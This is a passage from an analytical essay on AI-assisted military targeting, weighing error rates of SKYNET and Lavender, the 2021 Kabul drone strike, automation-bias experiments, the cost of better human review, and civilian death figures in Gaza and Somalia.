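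The base rate is a bigger problem, because couriers are extremely rare. If 1,000 of the 55 million phones belonged to couriers, the program would find 500 of them. With 99,000 false alarms, its precision would be about 0.5%, and even with 4,400 it would be about 10%. In the invented territory above, a program that wrongly flagged 0.5% of non-members had a precision of 91%, because one man in 17 was a member. SKYNET's random forest had a false-alarm rate almost three times lower, yet nearly everyone it flagged would have been innocent, because only one phone in 55,000 would belong to a courier.

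Grothoff and Porup (2016) first drew wide attention to these error rates in *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people*. They calculated that the lower rate would still mean 15,000 misclassified people, but they applied it to Pakistan's whole population. The NSA scored only 55 million phones, for which the same rate gives 4,400 misclassifications.

Patrick Ball, a statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, told Grothoff and Porup that the NSA's assessment was "completely bullshit" if it had trained and tested the program on the same records. The slides show that the analysts held each courier out of the training data before scoring him, but it is less clear whether they also held out the random phones. If they trained the program on the same 100,000 phones that they used to count false alarms, it had already been trained to classify those phones as innocent,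 and it would make more mistakes on phones outside the training data.

Ball's other objection, that there were too few known couriers to learn from, is hard to answer. If a program finds four couriers out of seven, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all couriers it would find is about 18% to 90%. The seven also came from a known cluster, so finding one of them with the other six as a guide is easier than finding a courier from an unrelated network. In SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?*, Ball made a milder criticism that seems a fair assessment of the slides. He called the algorithm itself good, but the training data insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation inadequate.

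George Danezis, a computer security researcher at University College London, pointed out that the number of false alarms depends on whom the agency scores. Suppose it scores only 20,000 people within two steps of a known suspect, and 200 of them are couriers. Finding half the couriers gives 100 correct names, and a false alarm rate of 0.18% adds about 36 wrong ones, so precision rises from 0.5% to 74%. In practice it would probably rise less, because a courier's friends and relatives behave more like him than strangers do. Still, the smaller number of false alarms is a strong argument against scoring everybody, which Lavender reportedly came close to doing.

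The slides also name Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, whom the program picked out. Grothoff and Porup call him the highest-rated target of all, but the slide shows only that he had the highest score among phones that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore. Zaidan often went to areas with militant activity to interview insurgents, so he did travel like a courier, which is the behaviour the analysts had set the program to detect. The serious mistake is that the slide lists him as a member of al-Qaeda.

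Of the 500 top-scoring phones, 21 were already under surveillance, when chance would have produced fewer than one. The analysts took this as a sign that the program was working, and it does suggest that the program had found a real pattern. But the NSA may have been watching those people for reasons unrelated to carrying messages, and the test does not show who was using the other 479 phones.

None of this establishes that SKYNET chose people to kill. Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) notes that the program's purpose was unclear and could have been surveillance. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* cites criticism from Ball and from Martin Robbins, a Guardian writer who disputed both The Intercept's presentation of the program and Grothoff and Porup's. The slides give the sceptics some support by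 describing the results as preliminary. An agency hunting al-Qaeda's leaders also has good reason to follow a courier rather than kill him.

The death toll is further evidence that the United States did not simply attack everyone on the list. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism estimated that drone strikes had killed between 2,500 and 4,000 people in Pakistan since 2004, far fewer than the list's 99,000 false alarms. Some flagged people may have died after further investigation, but Grothoff and Porup acknowledge that outsiders do not know what happened after the program produced its scores.

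### Eight hours watching the wrong car

People also misidentify targets without any scoring program. On 29 August 2021, during the American evacuation of Kabul, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier, a bombing at the airport had killed 13 American service members and more than 100 civilians.

General Kenneth McKenzie described the events leading to the strike in a briefing published by U.S. Central Command (2021), which he then led. In the 36 hours before the strike, his forces received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats. One recurring detail was that the local branch of Islamic State would use a white Corolla. At 8:52 a.m. a white Corolla arrived at a compound that the Americans associated with the group and had been watching with as many as six Reaper drones. A man there handed over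 a bag. The Americans followed the car around the city for eight hours as it made stops, and saw men load what they took to be explosives. They fired at 4:53 p.m., when the car was parked about three kilometres from the airport.

The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, and the containers in his car held water for his family. One of his stops was the office of Nutrition and Education International. McKenzie's phrase "which we now know" implies that the people watching Ahmadi did not know whose office it was at the time.

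The Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), a one-page summary of a classified report, attributes the civilian deaths to execution errors, confirmation bias (reading new information as support for what one already believes) and breakdowns in communication. The investigators interviewed 22 people directly involved and found that they had believed the car was a threat and that no law had been violated.

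Lieutenant General Sami Said, who led the investigation, told reporters that the intelligence had probably not failed. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he said the failure was in linking the intelligence to "that house and that car". Sixty reports of a coming attack make it much more likely that someone in Kabul is driving a bomb, but they provide very little evidence of which driver it is.

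Hours of watching the driver could have helped only if the watchers looked for things that a bomber is more likely to do than an aid worker. Both drive around, carry bags and load heavy containers. If both are equally likely to do something, seeing it should not change the odds. Suppose the watchers start by giving the driver a one in 1,000 chance of being a bomber, then wrongly treat each of ten ordinary errands as doubling the odds. They will conclude that he is slightly more likely than not to be a bomber, when the chance should still be one in 1,000.

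The Americans began following Ahmadi because he stopped at a suspect compound. The Intercept (2021) left this out when it read Said's findings as meaning that a laptop bag and a very common car had been enough to make him a target. Said explained that the bag stood out because the airport bomber had used a computer bag. But reporters later identified the compound as the home of Ahmadi's boss, whose laptop he was collecting. McKenzie maintained that the compound was connected to Islamic State and said that rockets came from it the next day. Even if he was right, a visit of a few minutes was weak evidence against a driver.

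McKenzie also said two things about time that are hard to reconcile. He stressed that this was "not a rushed strike", but later in the same briefing he said his forces "did not have the luxury of time" to study the driver's habits. Although they followed the car for a long time, eight hours was little time to learn a stranger's routine. They could probably have found out what the aid organisation's office was in that time, but the drone crews had nobody on the ground to ask.

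Said told reporters that careful viewing of the footage also showed evidence of a child in the compound two minutes before the launch. The strike cell had reported only two adult men. The support teams operating the drones could add context only through a secure chat, one of the communication breakdowns he described.

JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023) reports that the newspaper obtained 66 partly redacted pages of Central Command's own investigation after a lawsuit.

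The Kabul and Takhar strikes are evidence against the idea that identification is safe when humans do it. They do not show how often people misidentify targets, because both became famous for being mistakes. The Kabul strike is also a poor comparison for the old Israeli procedure, in which officers spent weeks or months building a file on a named man. The Americans were aiming at a car that seemed about to attack them, and they apparently did not know the driver's name.

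### Is there a fair comparison of machine and human error?

Calculating how often the wrong people are identified requires a count of all identifications, correct and incorrect. The largest collection of American records does not include one. WNYC Studios' *Military Documents Show U.S. Airstrikes Have Led to Thousands of Civilian Deaths* describes more than 1,300 Pentagon reports on civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018, which the New York Times obtained. These reports cannot all be counted as misidentifications, because civilians may die when the attacker chooses the wrong person or when they are standing near the right one. A strike on the wrong man may also never produce a report if nobody comes forward to say who he was. To calculate a rate, a researcher would have to sort the reports by cause and divide the misidentifications by all strikes of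 the same kind, including those that drew no complaint.

These figures are not enough to determine whether Lavender was better or worse than the officers it replaced. The 90% is the share of correct identifications among people a program had flagged, SKYNET's 0.18% is the share of innocent people wrongly flagged in a test on random phones, and Kabul is a single failure. The two percentages measure different things, so they can't be compared directly.

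In older American tests of Maven, the nearest thing to a direct comparison, human analysts did better than the software. But identifying a tank in a satellite image is much easier than determining whether a man belongs to a secret organisation. The result also does not include how often the analysts and the software reported objects that were not there.

A fair test would have to judge the analysts and the program against evidence that neither had seen. Captured membership records might work if nobody had used them to train the program. If other analysts judged the answers from the same files, the test would unfairly favor the analysts being tested, because the judges would tend to have the same habits and make the same mistakes.

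The test would also have to count the members that the program and the analysts each missed. An officer who approves only the ten most obvious names on a list of 1,000 will make hardly any false identifications, but his commander would not accept that as a replacement for a program that finds hundreds of fighters. A fair test would compare how many civilians each method flags when both find the same number of members. The result would also depend on how long the analysts had, because a program could be more accurate than an officer who spends 20 seconds on each name but less accurate than one who spends a day.

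The army could have gathered some of the missing evidence by checking who died in its strikes, but according to the officers, it had stopped doing so for attacks on junior suspects, the group for which it relied on Lavender most.

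## Do human reviewers catch the machine's errors?

Before the Israeli army bombed the home of a junior suspect marked by Lavender, an officer listened to check that the target's voice was male. The army assumed that the armed wings had no women in their ranks, so a woman's voice meant the program had probably made a mistake. B., a senior officer who used Lavender, told +972 Magazine that he spent about 20 seconds on each name and reviewed dozens a day. He said officers had checked more at first but stopped as they came to rely on the program.

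### What a male-voice check can find

If the 10% error rate from the army's sample held for the whole list, 3,700 of the 37,000 names would be wrong. If one in ten of those wrong names belonged to a woman, a flawless check for female voices would remove 370 errors and leave 3,330, reducing the share of wrong names only from 10% to 9.1%.

Nobody has published the share of women among the errors. Even if it were half, 1,850 wrong names would remain. The share was probably much lower, because the program looked for people who resembled known operatives, and the army believed those operatives were all men.

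Officers listen to check that each target is a man, which takes little time for what it does. At 20 seconds a name, they would find one mistake for every 33 minutes of work. Listening for longer would not help, because everyone left on the list after the check sounds like a man, including a policeman, a brother using a borrowed phone or a boy of 16 whose voice has broken. The officers said that nothing else in the procedure would reveal that a man was a civilian.

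The IDF says its directives require analysts to examine every target independently. Some outside researchers also doubt the 20-second account. In a footnote, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) calls the early reports that officers had only seconds to decide "likely incorrect". It cites the Washington Post's investigation and emphasizes how much uncertainty commanders were willing to accept. But the Post's sources also said that the army had halved the required corroboration and that some soldiers attacked without any. These objections are a reason to doubt that every unit worked as B.'s did, but a much weaker reason to doubt B.'s account of his own work.

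The army could settle much of this question by publishing how many men its analysts rejected. If officers only listened for a man's voice, they would have rejected about 1% of the names in the example, all of them women. If analysts examined the names as carefully as staff did the original sample, they should have rejected about 10%, mostly men. A much lower figure would need an explanation, such as a better program or a stricter threshold.

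### Experiments with students and volunteers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Some people make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject a machine's advice when it is better than their own judgment.

Relying on faulty automated systems and rejecting correct output have both contributed to deaths in war. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries helped cause two accidents that killed three people. The army's usual practice was to leave the automated settings on. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

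Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how far people would follow bad advice in a simulated drone war. They ran one experiment with 135 people at a university and another with 423 people online. Each of the 12 rounds went as follows:

1. Eight images flashed past, each for 650 milliseconds, with a symbol that marked the place as containing enemies or civilians.
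2. One image came back without its symbol, and the participant said which symbol it had carried.
3. A robot agreed or disagreed, at random.
4. The participant answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

The robot told participants it could be wrong, and the researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children. When the robot disagreed with them, participants still changed their answer 58% of the time in the first experiment and 67% in the second. In the first experiment, their accuracy fell from 72% before any advice to 54% after the robot had contradicted them. In the second, it fell from 65% to 41%.

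Changing an answer was less foolish than it sounds. Suppose a participant expects to be right 72% of the time and believes that the robot is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that the participant is right when they disagree is:

(0.72 × 0.2) ÷ (0.72 × 0.2 + 0.28 × 0.8) ≈ 0.39

So he should switch. The participants' mistake was to think the robot was good at the task, and they couldn't find out that it wasn't because nobody told them whether their answers were right. The Lavender officers were in a similar position once the army stopped checking who had died in strikes on junior suspects. They also had a better reason to trust the program, since the army had tested it and told them the result.

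*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using features such as the shape of its tail. They then received a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The researchers described the source of the recommendation as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

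In a study by Horowitz and Kahn, people changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they got advice. When the advice came from an AI, people who knew least about AI switched about 20% of the time, compared with 25% of the time for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

Some of the advice was right, so the study's measure includes changes for the better as well as for the worse. The participants' own judgment was also weak. In five practice rounds without a time limit, they got an average of 2.65 right, barely better than the 2.5 expected from guessing.

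### Experiments with cadets and soldiers

Kahn and colleagues repeated the aircraft experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey who had been to university. In the easier rounds with an AI adviser, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, against 9.0% for the civilians. These rates include rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds in which it was wrong, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate rates of 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the civilians.

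The cadets knew more about AI than the civilians and were much better at the task, getting 77% right during practice against the civilians' 52%. After the researchers adjusted for both differences, the cadets still followed wrong advice less often. Military training may be the reason, but the researchers acknowledge that they cannot prove it. They surveyed the civilians three years earlier and in nine countries.

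Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that aversion is much more common than automation bias. That figure looks too high, because the AI was right in only about half the rounds, so the cadets would have had to reject nearly 90% of its correct recommendations. The researchers counted 516 rounds, which is about how many easier rounds had AI advice, including those where the cadet already agreed with it. They therefore seem to have counted cadets who were right from the start as having rejected the advice.

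The study with the most relevant participants is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky. They built a close replica of a real targeting program and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike based on information from human intelligence officers than on information from the program. The gap was largest when the strike would do a lot of harm to civilians, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

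This is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically defer to software, but weaker evidence of whether they catch its mistakes. If soldiers approve 80% of the strikes that an analyst proposes and 70% of those that a program proposes, they are averse to the program, but they could still be approving 70% of its wrong targets. To measure how often soldiers catch errors, researchers would have to include targets they knew to be wrong and count how many the soldiers rejected. Shereshevsky himself warns that this is a single study with clear limits.

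People may also distrust a machine's moral advice while accepting its facts. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, one participant found the robot adviser "useful for intel" but did "not particularly trust it for advice". A membership score looks like intelligence, even though an officer who acts on it is making a moral decision.

Studies of students and online volunteers can show that a tendency exists, but they are a poor guide to how often trained staff give way to it. The cadets' results suggest that the civilian figures may be too high. But the cadets were answering a 12-minute survey for a tiny amount of course credit, and each reviewed ten aircraft. They had no superiors shouting for more targets and had not lost friends two days earlier. Given time to open the file, an analyst who has spent years reading intercepts should be better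 than any of them at spotting a wrong name.

### Why reviewers miss errors

The officers who used Lavender said the army asked them to treat the program's output almost as an order and did not require them to find out why it had picked someone. An officer who follows that rule approves wrong names whether or not he trusts the program. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that if procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, senior commanders are at fault. The Israeli experiment and the officers' testimony can therefore both be right, because soldiers may be suspicious of a targeting program when a researcher asks their opinion and still approve its targets in seconds when their commanders have decided the matter for them.

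Psychology matters more where reviewers are free to refuse. Errors are rare, and people tend to miss things they seldom see. A reviewer who has read 200 ordinary files in a row expects the next one to be ordinary and stops looking sooner.

The officer may be able to recognise only a small share of the program's errors. In the voice-check example, one name in 100 belongs to a woman, so an officer who reviews 50 names a day would hear a woman's voice about once every two days. For each mistake he caught this way, he would miss nine others without knowing it, so the program would seem to him to be right 99% of the time.

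Reviewers can become worse at catching errors when a program is more reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A more accurate program may still leave fewer errors overall. For example, 50 errors remain if a program makes 100 and reviewers catch half, but 18 remain if a better program makes 20 and reviewers catch a tenth.

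Careful reviewers also look worse when the machine's errors are rare. Suppose a reviewer rejects 60% of the civilians on a list and 10% of the militants. If 100 of 1,000 names are civilians, he rejects 60 civilians and 90 militants. If only ten are civilians, he rejects six civilians and 99 militants. A commander who looks at these results will see that most of the rejected names were real targets, and may press the reviewer to reject fewer, even though the legal presumption of civilian status favors rejecting doubtful names.

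Time pressure and fatigue probably make all this worse. In the aircraft experiment, people in the nine countries switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which gave them less time or hid more of the aircraft. But the harder rounds always came last, so some of the increase may be due to fatigue, which the experiment cannot separate from time pressure.

Lack of access to the evidence is a bigger problem than either, because a reviewer who sees only a name and a score has no basis for disagreeing. Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias only in the easier rounds of their study, because in the others a hidden feature made it impossible for participants to verify the answer. An officer who hears a voice and never opens the intercepts cannot verify the machine's answer either.

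AI can help people who have the evidence. Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, gave 30 people the same 50 media articles and let some of them use an AI tool that could search and summarise the articles and pick out names. Under time pressure, the people with the tool produced better assessments, and they did not become more confident in their sources. The sample was small, and the tool did not recommend targets.

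Reviewers can miss errors because the software has already removed the alternatives. War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes this problem from automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets but gives too much weight to the one the machine recommends. If a program attributes a phone to one man and leaves out his brother, who might also be using it, even a sceptical officer may not think of the brother.

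### What better review would cost

The table gives the rough time each remedy would take for a list of 1,000 names. To make the remedies comparable, the estimates use assumed times of 30 minutes for a normal review of a file and eight hours for an investigation from scratch.

| Method | Assumed work | Analysts' hours |
|---|---|---|
| Male-voice check, for comparison | 20 seconds per name | 6 |
| Judging before seeing the score | 30 minutes per name | 500 |
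| Reading contrary evidence | 5 minutes per name | 83 |
| Minimum review time | 10 minutes per name | 167 |
| Planted errors | 50 extra files at 30 minutes each | 25, on top of normal review |
| Second reviewer | 30 minutes per name | 500, on top of normal review |
| Random audit in depth | 50 files at 8 hours each | 400 |

Judging a file before seeing the machine's score forces an analyst to form his own opinion. Holbrook and colleagues recommend something similar, and cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which techniques that made people think analytically reduced their over-reliance on AI. But their own participants had given an answer before the robot spoke, and most gave it up when the robot disagreed. People in the aircraft experiment also answered first, and some still switched. To benefit from the first judgment, an army would have to stop the analyst from quietly changing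 it, for example by sending every disagreement with the machine to somebody else.

Hiding the score is also difficult, because an analyst who works through Lavender's list knows that everyone on it has passed the threshold. To conceal this, staff would have to mix in people who scored below the threshold, and adding 200 of them to 1,000 names would take another 100 hours. Even then, the analyst may already have picked up the program's biases. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, a 2023 report of three experiments, found that people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after it stopped helping them.

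Showing reviewers contrary evidence takes less work because it directs their attention to the facts most likely to change the decision. A screen might show that a suspect's phone had a new user last week, or that callers address him by another name. *Black Box Warfare* found that explanations reduced aversion to the program and led to more thoughtful evaluation. This is encouraging, but people who are less averse to the program may also approve more of its mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding, and that the best designs make people verify the output independently. A list of reasons to doubt the case against a suspect, with the original intercepts attached, is therefore more useful than a list of reasons to suspect him.

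A minimum review time is easy to enforce, but an officer can wait it out without examining the evidence. Even a long review can end in error, as when the Americans who followed Zemari Ahmadi's car in Kabul for eight hours still mistook him for a bomber. The rule would be most useful as a limit on volume. If each name takes at least ten minutes, one officer can approve no more than 48 in an eight-hour day, even if his superiors press him to go faster.

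Airport security software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices them. An army could similarly plant files on invented people, or on people it has already cleared, among the real files, provided the software made it impossible for approvals of planted files to reach the air force. If a reviewer rejected only 10 of 50 planted files, the army would know that he catches 20% of errors of that kind, give or take 11 percentage points.

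This looks like the best value of the six. It measures whether reviewers catch the machine's errors, and it gives them more errors to find, so they have a reason to keep looking. It can also teach them if they learn the answers afterwards. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* found that 32 analysts became better at telling real photographs from AI-generated ones after 30 minutes of training. Targeting errors may be harder to learn to spot, because AI-generated images often contain visible flaws, while a civilian's call records may look just like a militant's.

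Planted errors have to resemble real ones to show whether a review works. Planting files with women's voices would have made the Lavender review look excellent, because officers were checking whether the target was male. At 20 seconds per file, an officer would have reviewed fifty files on civilian men in about 17 minutes and approved all of them, so the army could have learned in one morning that the check did not protect civilian men.

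A second reviewer can catch what the first one missed. If each finds half the errors and they miss different ones at random, together they find 75%. If both rely on the same misleading phone records, they may miss the same errors and together find no more than 50%. The second reviewer should not know what the first decided, because people in the aircraft experiments often changed their answers for a human adviser too, and the cadets did so about as readily as for an AI. The army would have to decide what happens when the reviewers disagree. Dropping the name whenever either objects would protect more civilians and lose more real targets.

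In-depth random audits can find mistakes that a normal review could never catch, because auditors can look for new evidence. They also give reviewers a reason to be careful, since auditors might reopen any file. But a small audit can easily miss a serious problem. If a tenth of the approved names are wrong, an audit of 20 has a 12% chance of finding no errors (0.9²⁰), and an audit of 50 has about a 0.5% chance. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* recommends that an officer in each unit record both the system's flaws and its users' mistakes, as the armed services already do for accidents. Auditors would need those records to tell whether a wrong name came from the program or from a reviewer who had stopped reading the files.

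Any of these remedies can fail if an officer's superiors judge him by how many names he approves. Planted errors would let them also count how many mistakes he misses. If an officer approved 200 names a day and missed every planted civilian, his commander could see that before the next raid.

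## Does automation spare civilians or multiply attacks?

Supporters of targeting software expect better information to reduce civilian deaths per attack. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, a 2022 report from the American defence research organisation CNA, makes an early case for using AI this way. Critics expect that if targets take less work to produce, armies will launch more attacks, many of them on people and buildings they would once have considered not worth the effort.

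Both predictions can come true in the same war, because:

civilian deaths = attacks × civilian deaths per attack

Suppose an army carries out 100 attacks a month, which kill an average of three civilians each, or 300 in total. New software halves the average to 1.5, but it also supplies enough targets for 400 attacks a month, so the total doubles to 600. The extra attacks probably achieve less too, since the army was presumably already attacking its most valuable targets.

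More attacks can mean fewer deaths if they replace something deadlier. If the 300 extra attacks replaced artillery fire that would have killed 600 civilians, the total would be 600 deaths instead of 900. A fair comparison therefore has to include what the army would have done without the software, which is very hard to establish for a real war.

### Gaza

The Israeli military reported more than 12,000 targets in the first 27 days of the war in Gaza. According to Just Security, it attacked roughly 25,000 in just over two months, more than four times as many as in previous wars there. Just Security argues that Israel used to run out of targets and that AI has largely removed this limit.

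The May 2021 conflict is a useful comparison because the army was already using the Gospel, its program for recommending targets. The death counts below come from Palestinian health officials and the United Nations and include fighters.

| | May 2021 | 7 October to 2 November 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 11 | 27 | |
| Targets | 1,500 | 12,000 | |
| Targets per day | 136 | 444 | 3.3 times |
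| Palestinians killed in Gaza | About 250 | About 9,000 | |
| Deaths per target | 0.17 | 0.75 | 4.5 times |
| Deaths per day | 23 | 333 | 15 times |

Deaths per target rose even more than targets per day. If Israel had hit 444 targets a day at the 2021 death rate, about 74 people would have died each day instead of 333. A faster supply of targets therefore cannot explain the toll by itself.

These figures are rough. Some people in the 2023 count died in shelling or ground fighting, and Palestinian rockets that fell short killed people in both conflicts. The army may also have dropped several bombs on one target. But these problems seem unlikely to explain a 4.5-fold rise.

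Looser rules probably explain much of it. The officers who spoke to +972 Magazine said that in the first weeks the army allowed 15 to 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative Lavender had marked. For a senior commander, it sometimes allowed more than 100. In the war against Islamic State, the United States typically allowed no civilian deaths when targeting a low-level commander.

The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October 2023 had let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike. The Israeli military acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules had changed after the Hamas attack, but said its forces had followed the law. It had told the Guardian earlier that year that it does not strike when the expected harm is excessive.

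The allowance was a maximum, and the average number of deaths per strike must have been far lower. About 15,000 people died in the first six weeks, and 750 strikes that each killed 20 people would have accounted for all of those deaths.

The choice of bomb also affected the death toll. The army reportedly preferred unguided bombs for junior suspects, and these could kill neighbours even when the army had identified the target correctly. CNN reported in December 2023 that American intelligence believed 40 to 45% of the roughly 29,000 air-to-ground munitions Israel had used were unguided. The military replied to the Guardian that such bombs are standard in developed armies and that aircraft calculate the release point precisely. It also said that most of its munitions are guided, which is consistent with the American estimate.

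No program made commanders raise the ceiling or choose those bombs. Still, Lavender may have increased deaths per target as well as the number of targets, because it identified thousands of junior men as targets to be attacked at home beside their families. A long list of unimportant targets also gives an army a reason to use cheap weapons. The calculation in the table cannot separate these indirect effects of software from the effects of looser rules.

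The Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* says AI was not the only cause of the deaths. It quotes Yuval Abraham, the journalist who wrote the Lavender investigation, saying that AI gave Israel the results of carpet bombing while preserving the legitimacy of an attack based on data. His claim is plausible but hard to test, and it is partly about how commanders justified the bombing. After 7 October, the Israeli government wanted to destroy Hamas's military wing and might have accepted very high civilian losses even without any software.

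### Fighters as a share of the dead

In August 2025, +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian reported on an Israeli military intelligence database of more than 47,000 people whom the army considered active fighters in Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. As of May 2025, it listed about 8,900 of them as dead or probably dead. Gaza's health authorities had counted about 53,000 deaths by then, so the named fighters made up 17% of the total. The news organisations inferred that 83% of the dead were civilians.

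The 83% figure is not the rate at which the army identified the wrong person, because it also includes bystanders. Suppose an army always picks the right man, but each strike kills him and five bystanders. Fighters are then one in six of the dead, or 17%. If another army picks the wrong man half the time but never kills anyone else, fighters make up 50% of its dead, so it looks much better on this measure even though it is much worse at identification.

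The Gaza total also includes people killed by ground troops and in strikes on buildings, where nobody had tried to identify a particular man. The database would miss fighters whom the army killed without learning their names, so the true share of fighters could be higher. It could also be lower, because the health authorities' count left out many bodies still under the rubble, and the database would overstate how many fighters had died if Israeli staff recorded policemen as fighters.

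The military did not dispute the database's existence or its figures when +972 Magazine and Local Call first asked. It later told the Guardian that figures in the article were incorrect and did not reflect the data in its systems, but did not say which. Israeli officials have publicly claimed that about 20,000 militants were killed. Even if that is correct, more than 60% of the 53,000 dead were civilians.

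This is strong evidence that the campaign killed far more civilians than fighters, though it says little about Lavender's accuracy.

### Somalia before and after Maven

American forces brought Project Maven's computer vision to Baledogle, an air base in Somalia, in December 2017, according to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, compared the two years before that date with the two years after to test the claim that AI reduces harm. He worked with Airwars, which records civilian casualties and has tracked alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the counts.

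| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate accounts for about 19.

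The number of strikes clearly rose, but the rise in harm per strike could be chance. Only about nine of the earlier strikes (one in seven) harmed civilians, compared with about 31 of the later ones (one in five). With numbers this small, the share of strikes that harmed civilians may have risen by as much as 17 percentage points or fallen by about four. Shabibi is right that these records contain no evidence that Maven made strikes safer, but they don't rule out a small improvement.

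Policy changes around the same time also complicate the comparison. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed a requirement for near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians (The Intercept, 2020). The government also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Either change could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each one, even without any software.

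The rules were loosened nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period covers about 15 months of strict rules and nine months of looser ones. A better test would compare those last nine months with the months just after Maven arrived. It would cover fewer strikes, and fighting on the ground might still have changed, but the main rule change would come before both periods.

Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism reviewed 884 American and coalition air operations in four countries and also linked the civilian toll to the rules on who may authorise a strike and how much harm commanders may accept (Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia*). Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official responsible for civilian protection, said forces often find a suspect more easily at night, when he is at home with his relatives. The investigation used Airwars' data too, so it is not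 an independent check on the counts.

The counts are uncertain because they come largely from local reports. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that American actions killed between 91 and 167 civilians from 2007 to late 2025, while the United States had confirmed only five deaths. Shabibi's minimum for just four years, 104, is above the low end of that estimate for the whole campaign, presumably because he included weaker reports that the headline estimate leaves out. The uncertainty matters less for the trend if reporting quality stayed the same.

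Nobody outside the military knows which of the 153 strikes involved Maven. Shabibi (2026) notes in *Maven's dawn* that the number of strikes Maven aided remains classified, and he does not claim that Maven caused the increase. Bot Mutiny found no Pentagon response in the article. Palantir, which took a leading role in Maven after Google withdrew in 2018, replied that its technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war".

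Maven's early performance gives some reason to doubt that it made strikes safer. According to Manson, its first models detected objects correctly less than 30% of the time in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10%. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because engineers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. Colin Carroll, Maven's integration lead, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than America's better-known wars.

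A senior Somali security official told The Nation, for its article *Death From Above*, that there was "not enough intelligence to justify kinetic strikes". Better detection would not have solved this problem, because a program that finds every vehicle on a road still cannot establish who is inside.

An American raid in Syria shows how that can go wrong. In October 2019, three farm labourers were driving home past the village of Barisha while special forces attacked the nearby compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two of the men, and the third, Barakat, lost his right arm. The military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

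In this account, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but people assumed too much about its occupants. If Maven had missed the vehicle as well, the two men might have lived. An alert protects civilians only if the person who receives it tries to identify the people involved before ordering an attack.

### The strike on the school in Minab

American forces struck targets much faster in the war with Iran, hitting more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours, starting on 28 February 2026, and 5,500 by 11 March, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). This is about 460 a day, similar to Israel's pace in the first weeks in Gaza. A commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus says Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran.

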